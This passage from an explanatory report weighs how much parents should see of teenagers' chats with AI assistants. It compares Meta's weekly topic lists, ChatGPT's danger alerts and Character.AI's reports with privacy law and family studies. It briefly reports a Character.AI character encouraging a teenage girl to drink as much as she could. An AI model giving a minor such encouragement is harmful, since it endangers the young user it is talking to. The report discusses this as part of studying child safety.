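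Parents also wanted reports. Twenty asked for alerts, 13 for full transcripts and eight for summaries. Those who wanted transcripts or summaries often wanted them in addition to alerts. One parent wanted the full exchange because "it would say more about where my child is coming from". Another, looking at the "I love you" exchange, was content with a weekly summary of topics instead of an immediate alert.

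Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. Otherwise, what parents wanted to see depended more on the child than on the subject, and each parent tended to ask for the same few kinds of report whatever the topic. This weakens the case for varying reporting rules by subject. A parent who trusts one child and worries about another may want a different rule for each, and may not much care whether the topic is homework or health.

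The study is a useful record of what parents ask for but weak evidence about teenagers. Only 12 of the 24 parents spoke about a child aged 13 to 18, and the study included no interviews with children. Each example was a single question and answer, so nobody had to decide what to do about a conversation that changed over several weeks. The study also didn't test whether the parents were right about which exchanges were dangerous, or whether a report would have helped.

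### Meta's weekly list of topics

Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes a more limited form of visibility, a tab called Insights that shows parents the topics their teenager has asked Meta's assistant about in the past seven days. The tab is for parents who supervise a teenager's account on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram. Meta launched it in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and planned to extend it to other countries within weeks.

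The list first shows the parent broad topics, such as School, Entertainment, Lifestyle, Travel, Writing, and Health and Wellbeing. Tapping a topic opens its categories. Lifestyle includes fashion, food and holidays, for example, while Health and Wellbeing includes fitness, physical health and mental health.

A topic appears even if the assistant declined to answer. Meta aims to keep its assistant's replies to teenagers roughly within the limits of a film rated for ages 13 and over, so the assistant declines some questions or directs the teenager to other resources. A parent who sees "physical health" therefore can't tell whether the teenager got an explanation or a refusal. Someone who favours visibility would think it right to show the topic either way, because the question may matter more than the reply. But a teenager who got no help from the assistant might be annoyed to find that it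 had still reported the topic.

Each of the tool's lists covers a single app, so questions a teenager asks in Messenger do not appear in the list for Instagram, and anything they ask ChatGPT appears in neither. A parent who looks once a fortnight will miss half of what the lists would have shown.

Meta treats suicide and self-harm separately. When it launched the topic lists, it was still developing alerts to tell parents if their teenager tries to discuss either subject with the assistant. The word "tries" suggests that parents would be alerted even if the assistant refused to continue the conversation. The lists would give parents a rough idea of how their teenager ordinarily uses the assistant, and the alerts would warn them promptly about one kind of danger.

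### What the parent of the 15-year-old would learn

People who favour broad visibility would want the parent to learn something from all three of the 15-year-old's conversations.

Someone who holds this view firmly would want the parent to know that the teenager had asked about the contraceptive pill, so that the parent could ask about a partner. The parent may also know about a family history of blood clots, which makes some kinds of pill riskier and which a 15-year-old may never have heard of. Meta's list would probably show only "physical health", the same label as for a sprained ankle, and a firm supporter of this view would consider that too little.

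Under this view, a parent would need to learn about the party before Saturday night. A weekly list opened on Sunday is too late, and it may label the conversation only as "entertainment". Broad visibility would therefore have to mean an alert about alcohol or a transcript that the parent reads in time.

On this view, a parent should hear immediately when their teenager writes about self-harm, and should see the teenager's own words, which help the parent judge whether the thought was passing or the teenager has a plan. The parent might also want to read the previous weeks' conversations to see when the thoughts began and whether the assistant's replies had made things better or worse.

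### Does "mental health" tell a parent anything?

The main objection to topic summaries is that a label can alarm parents without informing them. A parent who sees only "mental health" cannot tell whether the teenager discussed suicidal thoughts, trouble sleeping before an exam or an essay for a psychology class, and may worry needlessly.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 1,000 teenagers have suicidal thoughts in a particular week and that all 10 raise them with the assistant. Another 150 ask about stress, sleep or something for school that the software also files under mental health. The label then appears for 160 families, and in about 6% of them the teenager has suicidal thoughts, compared with 1% of all the families. The label therefore carries some information, but if every parent who saw it concluded that their teenager had suicidal thoughts, 150 of the 160 would be wrong.

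Supporters reply that the label only needs to give the parent a reason to start a conversation. Meta worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on open-ended questions that parents can ask about their teenager's experiences with AI. The Insights tab links to these questions, which come with guidance on how to approach each one. If the teenager was worried about an exam, the family has a slightly awkward talk about exams, which may help. Parents can also interpret the label using what they already know. For example, "mental health" means something different in the week before finals than it does a month after a bereavement.

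This is a reasonable reply, though it depends a lot on the parent. A parent who asks how school has been going may hear about the exam. If the parent begins instead with "I see you've been asking about mental health," the conversation becomes about the monitoring, and the teenager can easily take the next question to an app that doesn't send parents a list. If being monitored also makes teenagers tell their parents less, the harm goes beyond a few awkward minutes. Meta reports that the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision more than doubled in a year, which is good evidence that parents want such tools but doesn't show how the conversations go.

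More detail would reduce the false alarms. A label such as "exam stress" would worry fewer parents, and a parent who could read the exchange would know within a minute that it was about an essay. But teenagers would lose privacy with each added detail, including the many who were never in danger. More detail also wouldn't help parents find out sooner if the list is weekly. If a teenager writes about self-harm on Monday night and the parent looks at the list on Sunday, the parent finds out six days later, however accurate the label is.

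## The view that conversations should stay private except in danger

A parent who can read every conversation will read many in which nothing is wrong. Some people think this takes too much privacy from teenagers and would keep conversations confidential unless there is serious danger. Many doctors and school counsellors see teenagers on similar terms.

### Why a teenager might need privacy

People who hold this view think privacy is part of growing up, because teenagers have to learn to run their own lives, including what to share and with whom. Citron and Waldman (2025), in *Rethinking Youth Privacy*, borrow a comparison from the legal scholar Franklin Zimring, who wrote that we should ask how old someone must be to learn to drive, rather than how old they must be to drive. By this reasoning, a 15-year-old should have some privacy before they are fully ready for it, because they need the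 practice.

Wanting privacy from a parent is also ordinary. Law professors Citron and Waldman cite studies of two-year-olds who retreat into small spaces at home and of children aged 9 to 16 who shut their doors on parents and siblings. Teenagers post song lyrics that their friends can decode but their mothers can't. A teenager who closes the chat window when a parent walks in may only want the same kind of privacy.

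Teenagers can also reason better than adults sometimes assume. Citron and Waldman quote a brief in which the American Psychological Association told the Supreme Court that by middle adolescence people reason about moral dilemmas, rules and relationships much as adults do. However, the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and colleagues found in 2009 that while general thinking skills reach adult levels at around 16, impulse control and resistance to peer pressure keep developing for years. A teenager who thinks sensibly about contraception when calm might still act rashly late at night. These findings support both keeping conversations private and making an exception for danger.

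Teenagers may also want privacy because a question is embarrassing. A 15-year-old may wonder whether it is normal for one breast to be larger than the other, or whether everyone else has already kissed somebody. Nobody is in danger, and a parent would probably answer kindly, but the teenager would still rather not ask them. If they expect the question to be reported to their parents, they may instead ask a friend who knows no more than they do.

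### When the parent is the danger

The case for telling parents assumes that they will help. A teenager whose father hits them might ask an assistant whether this counts as abuse and what happens if they tell a teacher. If the father reads the conversation, he learns that his child is thinking of reporting him. Even a topic summary of "family problems" could put the teenager at risk.

Teenagers who are gay or transgender can face a similar problem. Citron and Waldman write that adults have beaten children or thrown them out after discovering their sexuality or gender identity through their online activity. They cite a 2020 survey by the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ+ young people, in which 29% of respondents had been homeless, had been thrown out or had run away. In the charity's 2023 survey of 28,000 people aged 13 to 24, 56% of those who had wanted mental health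 care in the past year had been unable to get it. Of that group, 41% said they had not wanted to ask a parent or caregiver for permission. Citron and Waldman also cite a study which found that gay, lesbian and bisexual young adults who reported rejection by their parents were more than eight times as likely to report a suicide attempt.

These figures suggest that many teenagers have reason to fear a report, but they don't show how often parents found out by reading messages. The link between rejection and suicide attempts could also have several causes. An assistant's maker usually can't tell which homes are hostile, so it has to choose a rule that is tolerable in all of them. Under conditional confidentiality, a teenager in a hostile home can ask ordinary questions safely, but in a crisis the alert goes to the person they are afraid of.

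### What American privacy law gets wrong, according to Citron and Waldman

Silbaugh and Caplan-Bricker defended parents' authority over a child's privacy, but Citron and Waldman think lawmakers have confused a parent's control over a child's information with the child's privacy. They call the result the parental control model.

Citron and Waldman's main example is the parental consent that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires for children under 13. Congress called this children's privacy, but the parent makes the decision and nobody has to ask the child. The parent's role ends when the child turns 13, and the teenager then gets the same protection from companies as an adult, which they consider negligible. They also point to a 2023 Utah law that let parents monitor a child's social media account without the child's knowledge.

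Citron and Waldman argue that this model doesn't even protect children from companies. Parents can't follow dozens of privacy policies, and once they click "agree", the company can carry on as before. Mothers do most of the extra work. They compare the model to the plastics industry's enthusiasm for recycling, which made waste the customer's responsibility instead of the producer's. Citron and Waldman would rather regulate the companies directly, consult young people about the rules, and encourage parents to act as their children's partners.

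This is a persuasive case against giving parents exclusive control. Citron and Waldman accept that parents will still be involved in their children's digital lives, but they may not welcome danger alerts. They list school software that monitors pupils' devices for signs of suicidal thoughts among the threats to young people's privacy. To send a danger alert, a company has to scan the teenager's conversations with software and have employees read some of them. Conditional confidentiality therefore protects a teenager's privacy from their parents by trusting a company with everything the teenager writes.

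ChatGPT's settings illustrate the problem. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, in a copy from 30 November 2026, a default setting lets the company use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models. The parent can turn this setting off, but the teenager can't change it while the accounts are linked.

### A right that grows with the child

International law supports the teenager's claim to privacy. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy and correspondence. It also recognises parents' right to guide a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Parents should therefore supervise a 15-year-old less closely than an eight-year-old, and they do not neglect their duty by doing so.

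The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) applies the Convention on the Rights of the Child to digital technology. One child the Committee consulted said that technology "introduced me to major aspects of how I identify myself". The Committee concluded that parents' monitoring should be proportionate and respect the child's evolving capacities. It warned that careless monitoring can keep a child from contacting a helpline or looking up a sensitive subject. The Committee still saw a role for parents, and Livingstone (2021), in *Children's rights and parental responsibilities in a digital world*, counts 51 mentions of parents and caregivers in the comment.

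The Committee's principles count against giving parents routine access to a 15-year-old's transcripts. They also raise a difficulty for danger alerts, because the Committee said that digital surveillance of children should not be routine or indiscriminate, and software that looks for danger has to check conversations routinely. A defender of alerts could answer that the teenager knows about the checking and can stop using the assistant, and that the parent sees almost nothing. General comments are only the Committee's interpretation of the treaty, which the United States has never ratified.

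Ortiz De Leon (2025), in *The Youth Online Safety Movement Needs to Respect Children's Autonomy*, bases proposals for parental controls on the idea of evolving capacities. From age 16, teenagers would regain access to non-sensitive content by default, and older teenagers could appeal against restrictions. An invisible list of "trusted topics" would let LGBTQ+ teenagers reach supportive material without alerting their parents, which might protect a teenager in a hostile home. But a company that told parents they could see all the restrictions while hiding the exceptions would be deceiving them. It could avoid this by telling every parent that some subjects stay private.

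English law has a more practical test for when a young person can act without a parent. In 1982, Victoria Gillick sued her local health authority and the government to stop doctors giving contraceptive advice or treatment to under-16s without parental consent. She lost in the High Court, won in the Court of Appeal, and lost by three to two in the House of Lords in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). Lord Scarman wrote that a minor's capacity to decide depends on having enough understanding and intelligence rather than on a fixed age.

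Under *Gillick*, a doctor can give a girl under 16 contraception without her parents' knowledge only if she understands the advice and the doctor cannot persuade her to involve her parents. She must also be likely to have sex anyway, her health must be at risk without the advice, and receiving it must be in her best interests. MDU's *Gillick competence*, guidance from an organisation that gives British doctors legal support, says that doctors also apply the test to other treatments and judge competence separately for each decision. A 15-year-old might be competent to choose the pill but not to refuse a major operation.

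In *R (Axon) v Secretary of State for Health* (2006), Sue Axon, a mother, asked the High Court to rule that doctors must generally tell parents before giving a child advice on sexual matters. The judge rejected the claim, but wrote that "everybody must hope" young people will discuss these matters with their parents as early as possible. He also thought parents were the best judges of a young person's welfare in the overwhelming majority of cases. Someone can agree with him about most parents and still think doctors should keep what a young person tells them private.

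An assistant can't apply the *Gillick* test as a doctor does, because it can't examine the teenager or be sure how old they are. But the test governs treatment, and explaining how the pill works carries much less risk than prescribing it. If a 15-year-old can sometimes get the pill in confidence, it is hard to see why their parents should be told that they asked about it. In American courts, the mature minor doctrine similarly lets some minors consent to treatment over their parents' objections. Citron and Waldman complain that American youth privacy law has no such flexibility.

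### How ChatGPT's alerts work

ChatGPT's parental controls are the main working example of conditional confidentiality. Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link accounts, which the other must accept. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. Safety alerts are on by default but can take a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked.

When OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out. The message briefly describes the type of concern and may link to sources of support. It doesn't include any of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript even if the parent asks. OpenAI advises the parent to ask about the teenager's immediate safety,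 listen without judgment and help them contact a professional or someone they trust.

Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted at the launch that teenagers can unlink their accounts from their parents' whenever they like. The parent gets a notice, but safety alerts for the account stop. The arrangement therefore depends on the teenager's continuing consent much more than most parental controls do. A teenager who wants to hide a crisis can stop the alerts, although an unexplained notice of unlinking may prompt a parent to ask what is wrong.

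Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, explained OpenAI's reasoning two weeks before the launch. He argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of legal protection that conversations with a doctor or lawyer have. For teenagers, however, he wrote, "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom". If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. He acknowledged that these principles conflict and that not everyone would agree with the company's choices.

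Altman's ranking doesn't settle how much privacy a teenager should have. If safety always came first, even a tiny gain in safety would justify giving parents every transcript. OpenAI withholds transcripts, so it must think some gains are too small to justify the loss of privacy. The comparison with doctors also supports more privacy for teenagers than the ranking does, since English doctors can keep what a 15-year-old tells them confidential.

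Altman's promise to contact parents was also broader than the system OpenAI launched. It covered any suicidal user under 18, but the alerts go only to parents with linked accounts. Parents who haven't linked accounts would not receive an alert, even though their teenager could be in just as much danger.

Contact with the authorities has remained the least developed part. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August, said the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Three weeks later, its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) described police involvement as a possible "next step" in a rare emergency if the company couldn't reach a parent. OpenAI was still working out the process when the controls launched. The November 2026 help page for parents doesn't describe one, and asks parents to call emergency services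 themselves if someone may be in immediate danger.

### What OpenAI has added since the launch

At first, the alerts concerned only self-harm. OpenAI has since added several other reasons to contact a parent.

| Reason for the message | Added | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Serious concern about self-harm | September 2025 | Trained reviewers assess it first |
| Permanent closure of the account over violence | July 2026 | May follow a different process |
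| Behaviour that may be linked to disordered eating | August 2026 | Trained reviewers assess it first |
| ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends the account over a serious concern about violence | November 2026, still reaching accounts gradually | May follow a different process |

The notices about violence followed criticism of how OpenAI had handled a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026) reports that the company had banned the suspect's account without telling the authorities, and that Altman apologised. OpenAI developed the new notice with Moonshot, a firm that works against online violence. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, said the notice would give families "the chance to step in early and seek help".

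OpenAI intends the violence notices to be narrow, excluding fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger and abstract questions. A teenager's bloody horror story should therefore not prompt a message to parents. The company handles danger to other people differently from self-harm. It explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't stated the target, method and time.

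The eating disorder alerts that OpenAI announced on 18 August with ChatGPT for Teens also extend the exception for danger. An eating disorder can kill, but it usually develops over months, so an alert may reach a parent well before an emergency. An alert that early is closer to a report on the teenager's health than a warning of immediate danger.

### How serious and how certain the danger must be

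People who accept conditional confidentiality disagree about what counts as danger. Some would limit alerts to threats to life, partly because a teenager can remember the promise "we will contact your parent only if someone's life is at risk". Each new exception makes the promise harder to explain and an alert more likely to surprise the teenager. Others would include eating disorders, drug use or sexual exploitation, which can badly damage a teenager's health long before they become life-threatening. Drug use and exploitation are not among ChatGPT's listed reasons for contacting a parent.

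They also disagree about how much evidence an alert needs. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, B the good an alert does if it is, and C the harm it does if it isn't. An alert does more good than harm on average when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C). If helping one teenager in real danger is worth 19 false alarms, the company should alert the parent whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. If it is worth only four, the threshold is 20%.

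OpenAI leans towards alerting. At the launch it acknowledged that it might sometimes raise a false alarm, but thought this better than staying silent. That seems right for a family in which a false alarm leads to an awkward conversation and a hug. In a hostile home, C could be far larger, because the parent may search the teenager's room or demand to know what they wrote. If alerting that parent would make things worse even when the danger is real, B is negative and the alert isn't justified, however certain the company is of the danger. The company rarely knows enough about a family to adjust the threshold, so it has to compromise.

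### Whether the teenager hears first

OpenAI describes giving adults more warning than teenagers before it alerts someone about them. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name another adult for the company to notify in a crisis. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation with them. Reviewers decide whether to send a message only after this warning. OpenAI's help page for parents and teenagers mentions no such warning before an alert about a linked teenager.

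A warning would let the teenager tell their mother first, in their own words, or explain that they had been quoting a song. They would also learn that the assistant keeps to its stated terms, which could matter the next time they are in trouble. But a teenager in acute distress might respond by leaving the house or unlinking the account before the reviewers finish.

The company could reduce that last risk by letting any alert already under review go ahead after the accounts are unlinked, provided it told teenagers when they linked that it would do this. In the most urgent cases, it could tell the teenager at the same time as the parent. Either would be fairer than letting teenagers find out when someone comes to check on them.

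### Who should receive the alert

If the parent may be the danger, an alert could go to someone else. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring whether teenagers could name a trusted emergency contact "with parental oversight", but when it launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, it limited the feature to adults. Alerts about a teenager with a linked account can go only to the linked parent or guardian, and the help page describes no exception for cases where that person may be the danger.

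Parental oversight of a teenager's choice of trusted adult would help in many families. The teenager might prefer an aunt because she is calmer, and the parents might agree. Oversight would help much less in an abusive home, where the parent could veto anybody likely to intervene. Letting the teenager choose alone is also risky, because they might name a 25-year-old boyfriend.

Another approach is to share child protection concerns with the relevant agencies. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, advises people who work with children to always do this, even if the child asks them not to. This protects the child's confidence less than a promise of secrecy would, but it doesn't send the accusation to the person accused. A company would find this harder to do well than a teacher would, because it may not know the child's name or address and has only what the child wrote. A mistaken report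 could also bring officials to a family that has done nothing wrong. Even so, sending an alert to the linked parent is hard to defend when the teenager has described abuse by that parent, and a reviewer who has read the conversation could notice the accusation.

### What the view means for the 15-year-old

Under conditional confidentiality, the 15-year-old's parent would not learn about the contraception question. The assistant could answer it accurately, mention that a doctor or clinic can advise in confidence where the law allows, and suggest talking to a parent if that feels safe. This is close to what a doctor should do under *Gillick*. If the teenager wrote that an adult partner was pressuring them into sex, most people who hold this view would want someone to intervene, but ChatGPT's listed alerts don't cover that situation.

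The party would also stay private. Drinking at 15 carries risks, but most supporters wouldn't count one party as serious harm, and the assistant can still encourage the teenager to arrange a lift. They would tolerate the parent going to bed believing something false, which many parents will find hard to accept. The answer changes if the teenager writes at midnight that a friend has passed out and won't wake up. The assistant should then tell them to call an ambulance at once. An alert to a parent would probably arrive too late to be the main response, since OpenAI only aims to complete its reviews within an hour, even for Trusted Contact.

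The exception to privacy exists for cases like thoughts of self-harm, but the parent wouldn't necessarily hear about them. If the teenager describes a passing thought and no plan, reviewers might reasonably send no alert, and the assistant should encourage the teenager to tell someone. If the teenager describes a plan for that night, reviewers should alert the parent. The parent would learn only that there is a serious concern about self-harm, and would have to talk to their child to find out more.

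### Do parents hear too late?

Critics of this view object that parents who are alerted only to serious danger learn of a problem only once it is already serious. The lawsuit over Mathias Habib's death suggests that a parent might have helped weeks earlier. OpenAI also warns that its safety notifications are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

The objection is partly right. A company can send alerts earlier by acting on weaker signs, as OpenAI has done with eating disorders and suspended accounts, but each step brings more false alarms and less privacy. Supporters can also reply that early help doesn't require a report. An assistant that notices a teenager has slept badly for two weeks can suggest a doctor, a school counsellor or a conversation at home, though this works only if the teenager takes the suggestion.

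Supporters have a better reply if privacy affects what teenagers write. In an invented example, 100 teenagers are heading for a crisis. Under conditional confidentiality, 60 of them confide in the assistant and the software catches 70% of those cases, so the parents of 42 find out, but late. With transcript access, only 30 still confide and their parents notice in 80% of cases, so the parents of 24 find out, but weeks earlier. With these numbers, transcript access does more good only if an early warning is worth more than 1.75 times as much as a late one.

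The result depends heavily on how many teenagers would stop confiding. If 50 of the 100 kept writing honestly while their parents could read the conversations, 40 parents would find out, almost as many as under conditional confidentiality, and they would find out weeks sooner. The argument for waiting until there is danger would then depend mostly on the teenagers who were never heading for a crisis and those who have reason to fear their parents.

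## The view that the teenager should do the telling, with the assistant's help

Transcripts and danger alerts inform the parent without the teenager having to say anything. Some people think the teenager should tell the parent instead, with the assistant's help. They agree that parents need to know about some things, but they think it's better for a parent to hear about a problem from their child than from a company, because the two are then already talking and the parent doesn't have to start by explaining how they found out.

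The teenager also benefits from doing the telling, because they can pick a moment when the parent isn't tired or angry, leave out what concerns only their friends, and say what they would like to happen. If a company tells a parent that their child plans to drink on Saturday, the parent has a reason to say no. The teenager can instead ask for something the parent can agree to, such as being picked up at midnight.

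Under this view, the assistant has to raise the idea of telling someone, which a rule of no reports wouldn't require. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Some presumably wanted to keep it private, and an assistant shouldn't keep pressing them to tell someone. Others may not have known how to start.

### What the assistant would do

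The assistant would first ask whether anyone at home knows, and give a reason suited to the problem for telling them. It should also ask how the parent is likely to react. If a teenager says their father hits them, the assistant should suggest a school counsellor or another adult, and not encourage them to confide in him.

If the teenager wants to tell a parent, the assistant can help them work out what to say. It might ask which part is hardest to say, suggest an opening sentence, or play a cross mother so the teenager can practise staying calm. It could also draft a short summary for the teenager to edit and send. The summary should go out as the teenager's own message, because a parent might take one sent under the assistant's name for a complete account.

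Nothing should leave the conversation until the teenager has seen the exact text and the recipient's name and has agreed. That agreement should cover only one message, so a teenager who agrees to tell their mother about a party has not agreed to weekly summaries.

Parents can also make it easier for teenagers to tell them things. Meta provides conversation starters for parents with a list of the teenager's topics, but OpenAI's *Tips for talking to your teen about AI* has questions parents can ask without such a list. A parent can ask to see a recent school prompt with anything personal removed, or ask in advance how the teenager would want them to respond to a safety alert.

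### The party, two days before

Suppose the 15-year-old asks on Thursday how to drink at Saturday's party without getting ill. The assistant gives safety advice and asks how the teenager is getting home. The teenager says somebody's brother is driving. The assistant asks whether he'll be drinking, and the teenager says he probably will, since everyone will. The assistant says the drive is the most dangerous part of the plan and asks who else could collect them. The teenager writes, "My mum, but she thinks I'm staying at a friend's."

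The assistant asks what would happen if the teenager's mother knew about the party, and the teenager answers, "She'd say I can't go." The assistant can't honestly promise otherwise, so it replies that she might say no, but she might also be relieved to hear about it before Saturday. It offers a draft: "Mum, there's a party on Saturday and people will be drinking. I'd like to go, and I'd like you to pick me up at midnight. Can we talk tonight?"

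The teenager deletes the words about drinking. They are entitled to edit their own message, but their mother would then agree to the party without knowing the fact she would care about most. The assistant can point this out once and suggest milder wording, such as "there'll probably be alcohol". If the teenager still wants to leave it out, the assistant can let them send the shorter message, but it should refuse to add that nobody will be drinking.

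The teenager closes the chat without sending anything. They may tell their mother in the car on Friday, or they may go to the party and get a lift home from the brother. The assistant won't find out which, and supporters of this view have to accept that risk.

### What 13 families asked for

*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, a 2025 study by Zikai Wen, Lanjing Liu and Yaxing Yao, includes a fairly detailed design for such an assistant. They recruited 13 American parents, each with a child aged 13 to 15, and interviewed parent and child separately for 20 minutes about ChatGPT and similar programs. A week later, each pair returned for a two-hour session to imagine how future AI agents might help at home, with parent and child each taking the other's point of view. They worked out what data each idea would need, separately rated how comfortable they were with sharing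 it, and then drew up rules together.

The families imagined three kinds of agent: a household manager, a private tutor and a family therapist. They expected a different degree of privacy from each. One family wanted the household manager to alert the mother if her child used her shopping account to buy beer, but what a child told the therapist could stay private unless there was a significant risk. Children wanted to talk a problem over with an agent before raising it with their parents on their own terms. Parents welcomed this, although one father insisted that in the end he and his daughter should be communicating "not through the AI". Some children, including a 13-year-old who told his mother "I don't need a talking buddy", did not want to confide in a program at all.

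Wen, Liu and Yao drew four proposals from these sessions:

- With separate memories, each agent keeps what it learns to itself, so the tutor doesn't know what the teenager told the therapist.
- Consent happens in conversation. The agent asks in ordinary words when sharing something would help, instead of relying on a settings page.
- Sharing is selective. Once the teenager agrees, the agent passes on only the relevant point and leaves out the rest.
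- Memory changes over time. The system gradually discards what it has stored, keeps what relates to safety, and adapts as relationships in the family change.

Under the proposal about memory, the system would keep information such as a 13-year-old's mention of self-harm, even though the same teenager might be glad to have it deleted at 17.

The consent rules mostly govern what the agents share with one another. For parents, the design adds a "duty to disclose", with criteria that the parents set. In the study's example, a teenager is overwhelmed by exams and by hurtful rumours in an online class forum. If the teenager mentions self-harm, the therapist agent explains that their parents need to know and helps them prepare to tell them. If they haven't done so by the end of an agreed period, the agent tells the parents and lets the teenager know. The agent tells the parents first only if the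 danger is immediate. Otherwise, the teenager gets advance warning, which OpenAI's help page doesn't mention for the company's own alerts.

Much depends on the criteria for involving a parent. If a parent added alcohol to the list, the conversation about the party would become an order to confess by Saturday. No one in the study used such a system. The families, most of them comfortably off, described what they imagined they would want, and a teenager may feel differently when the agent says it has to involve their mother.

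### Eleven mothers and teenagers on Character.AI

In *Exploring AI Companions Together*, Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues (2026) had families use Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Sixteen families with a teenager aged 13 to 15 began the four-week study and 11 finished, all of them pairs of mother and teenager. After an introductory call, each pair chatted with at least three characters the researchers suggested, and the next week they picked two themselves. Then the teenagers used the app alone. On days when they used it, they had a five-minute check-in with their mother and told her only what they felt comfortable sharing.

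Several families said they had talked more than usual. One mother, Yuna (all names are pseudonyms), doubted that they would otherwise have had such a long conversation. A 13-year-old called the experience "peculiar" because "usually that doesn't happen". The chats with the characters also gave families something specific to discuss. One character encouraged a girl called Ella to drink as much as she could, which she took for a joke until her mother pointed it out. Another mother was reassured to see her daughter make up an Instagram name when a character asked for hers. By the end, some mothers were less afraid of the technology, and Ella's mother recommended it to other parents as a way to start a conversation with a teenager who "likes to have some walls up".

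Having a parent watch also affected how a teenager behaved. A boy called Lucas said he felt he could insult the characters when he was on his own, and confirmed that his mother's presence had made the difference. A parent who sits beside a teenager may therefore not learn how the teenager behaves alone.

Gupta and colleagues sensibly conclude that companies should help families explore these apps together and let teenagers choose which exchanges to bring to a parent, instead of producing automatic summaries. But the study didn't compare the two approaches, and the extra conversation happened partly because the researchers had assigned it. Ten of the 11 households had incomes of at least $100,000, and most pairs described a trusting relationship from the start. Laughing with a parent about a talking mushroom is also much easier than telling them about self-harm. The study shows that some families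 enjoy talking about chatbots when they have a reason to, but not whether their teenagers later told them more about anything else.

### Parental Insights, which the teenager switches on

Character.AI already has a reporting tool, Parental Insights, that the teenager initiates. When it launched in March 2025, it sent the parent a weekly email showing the teenager's average daily time on the app, most-used characters and time spent with each, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). The company's Safety Center still described a weekly report of time and top characters in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool* quotes the tool's terms, under which a teenager could ask to remove a parent but the parent had to confirm the request.

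A version that appears to be newer shares less. According to an undated copy of Character.AI's help page on the site of k-ID, which handles questions about the feature, the teenager invites an adult, who must prove they are an adult. The adult then sees daily screen time totals and gets a weekly digest, but can't see messages or other content or set time limits. Either of them can disconnect at any time, and the adult is notified if the teenager does. The app records screen time from the day the account opens, so the adult can also see how much the teenager used it before they connected.

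The teenager therefore decides whether to share information, but not which information to share. The parent sees the same hour with a character whether the teenager spent it on a silly argument or a confession. The tool is now even less relevant to confiding, because Character.AI no longer allows under-18s to have open-ended chats with its characters. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, says the change took effect on 25 November 2025. Teenagers can still make videos and stories there.

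Character.AI's bankruptcy has also shown that teenagers who may have kept their chats private by never inviting a parent had no similar control over who might buy them. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale of those chats. The company has since chosen a buyer for the app, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...* (2026), but the deal still faces a court hearing in December.

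### Teaching teenagers to handle risk

Assisted telling fits a broader approach in online safety research, which aims to make teenagers better at dealing with risk instead of keeping all risk away from them. Park, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety*, call this resilience. They argue that restriction and surveillance may protect teenagers for a while, but damage trust and don't teach them to manage risk themselves. A resilient teenager, in this sense, can recognise a bad situation, respond to it and recover afterwards. One way to respond is to ask a parent for help.

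One method is the nudge, a small prompt at the moment of risk that leaves the decision with the teenager, such as "How are you getting home?" Another is to have family members oversee one another. Park and colleagues describe an app that lets parents and teenagers see which apps are on each other's phones and what data those apps can use. They can comment on each other's choices and hide any app they want to keep private. When 19 pairs tried it in a laboratory, both parents and teenagers liked seeing each other's apps, and the app started discussions. But parents were uneasy about giving up control, and teenagers felt it wasn't their place to supervise their parents.

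The same group asked 173 people aged 13 to 21 to upload their private Instagram messages and mark the risky ones. Those who reported the most self-harm offline had not written about it in the conversations they marked as unsafe, which were more often sexual. Teenagers may be franker with a chatbot than in messages to other people, but the finding supports the idea that a teenager can tell a parent things that someone reading their messages would miss.

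There is less evidence that the approach keeps teenagers safe. Park and colleagues wrote a position paper, and many of the studies they describe were unfinished. For example, they had designed scenarios with 14 teenagers for a test of nudges but had not yet run it.

### Who would choose to tell?

The most serious objection is that the teenagers in most danger may be the least likely to tell anyone. A teenager who gets on well with their parents needs little help to mention a party, but one who is planning to hurt themselves, or whose adult partner has told them to keep quiet, has strong reasons to decline every offer of help. Tools that depend on the teenager's cooperation have the same weakness. Parental Insights works only if the teenager switches it on, and Futurism called the original version "absurdly easy for teens to bypass". Some teenagers also have nobody to tell. Park and colleagues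 point out that young people in foster care often lack a parent who is involved in their life online.

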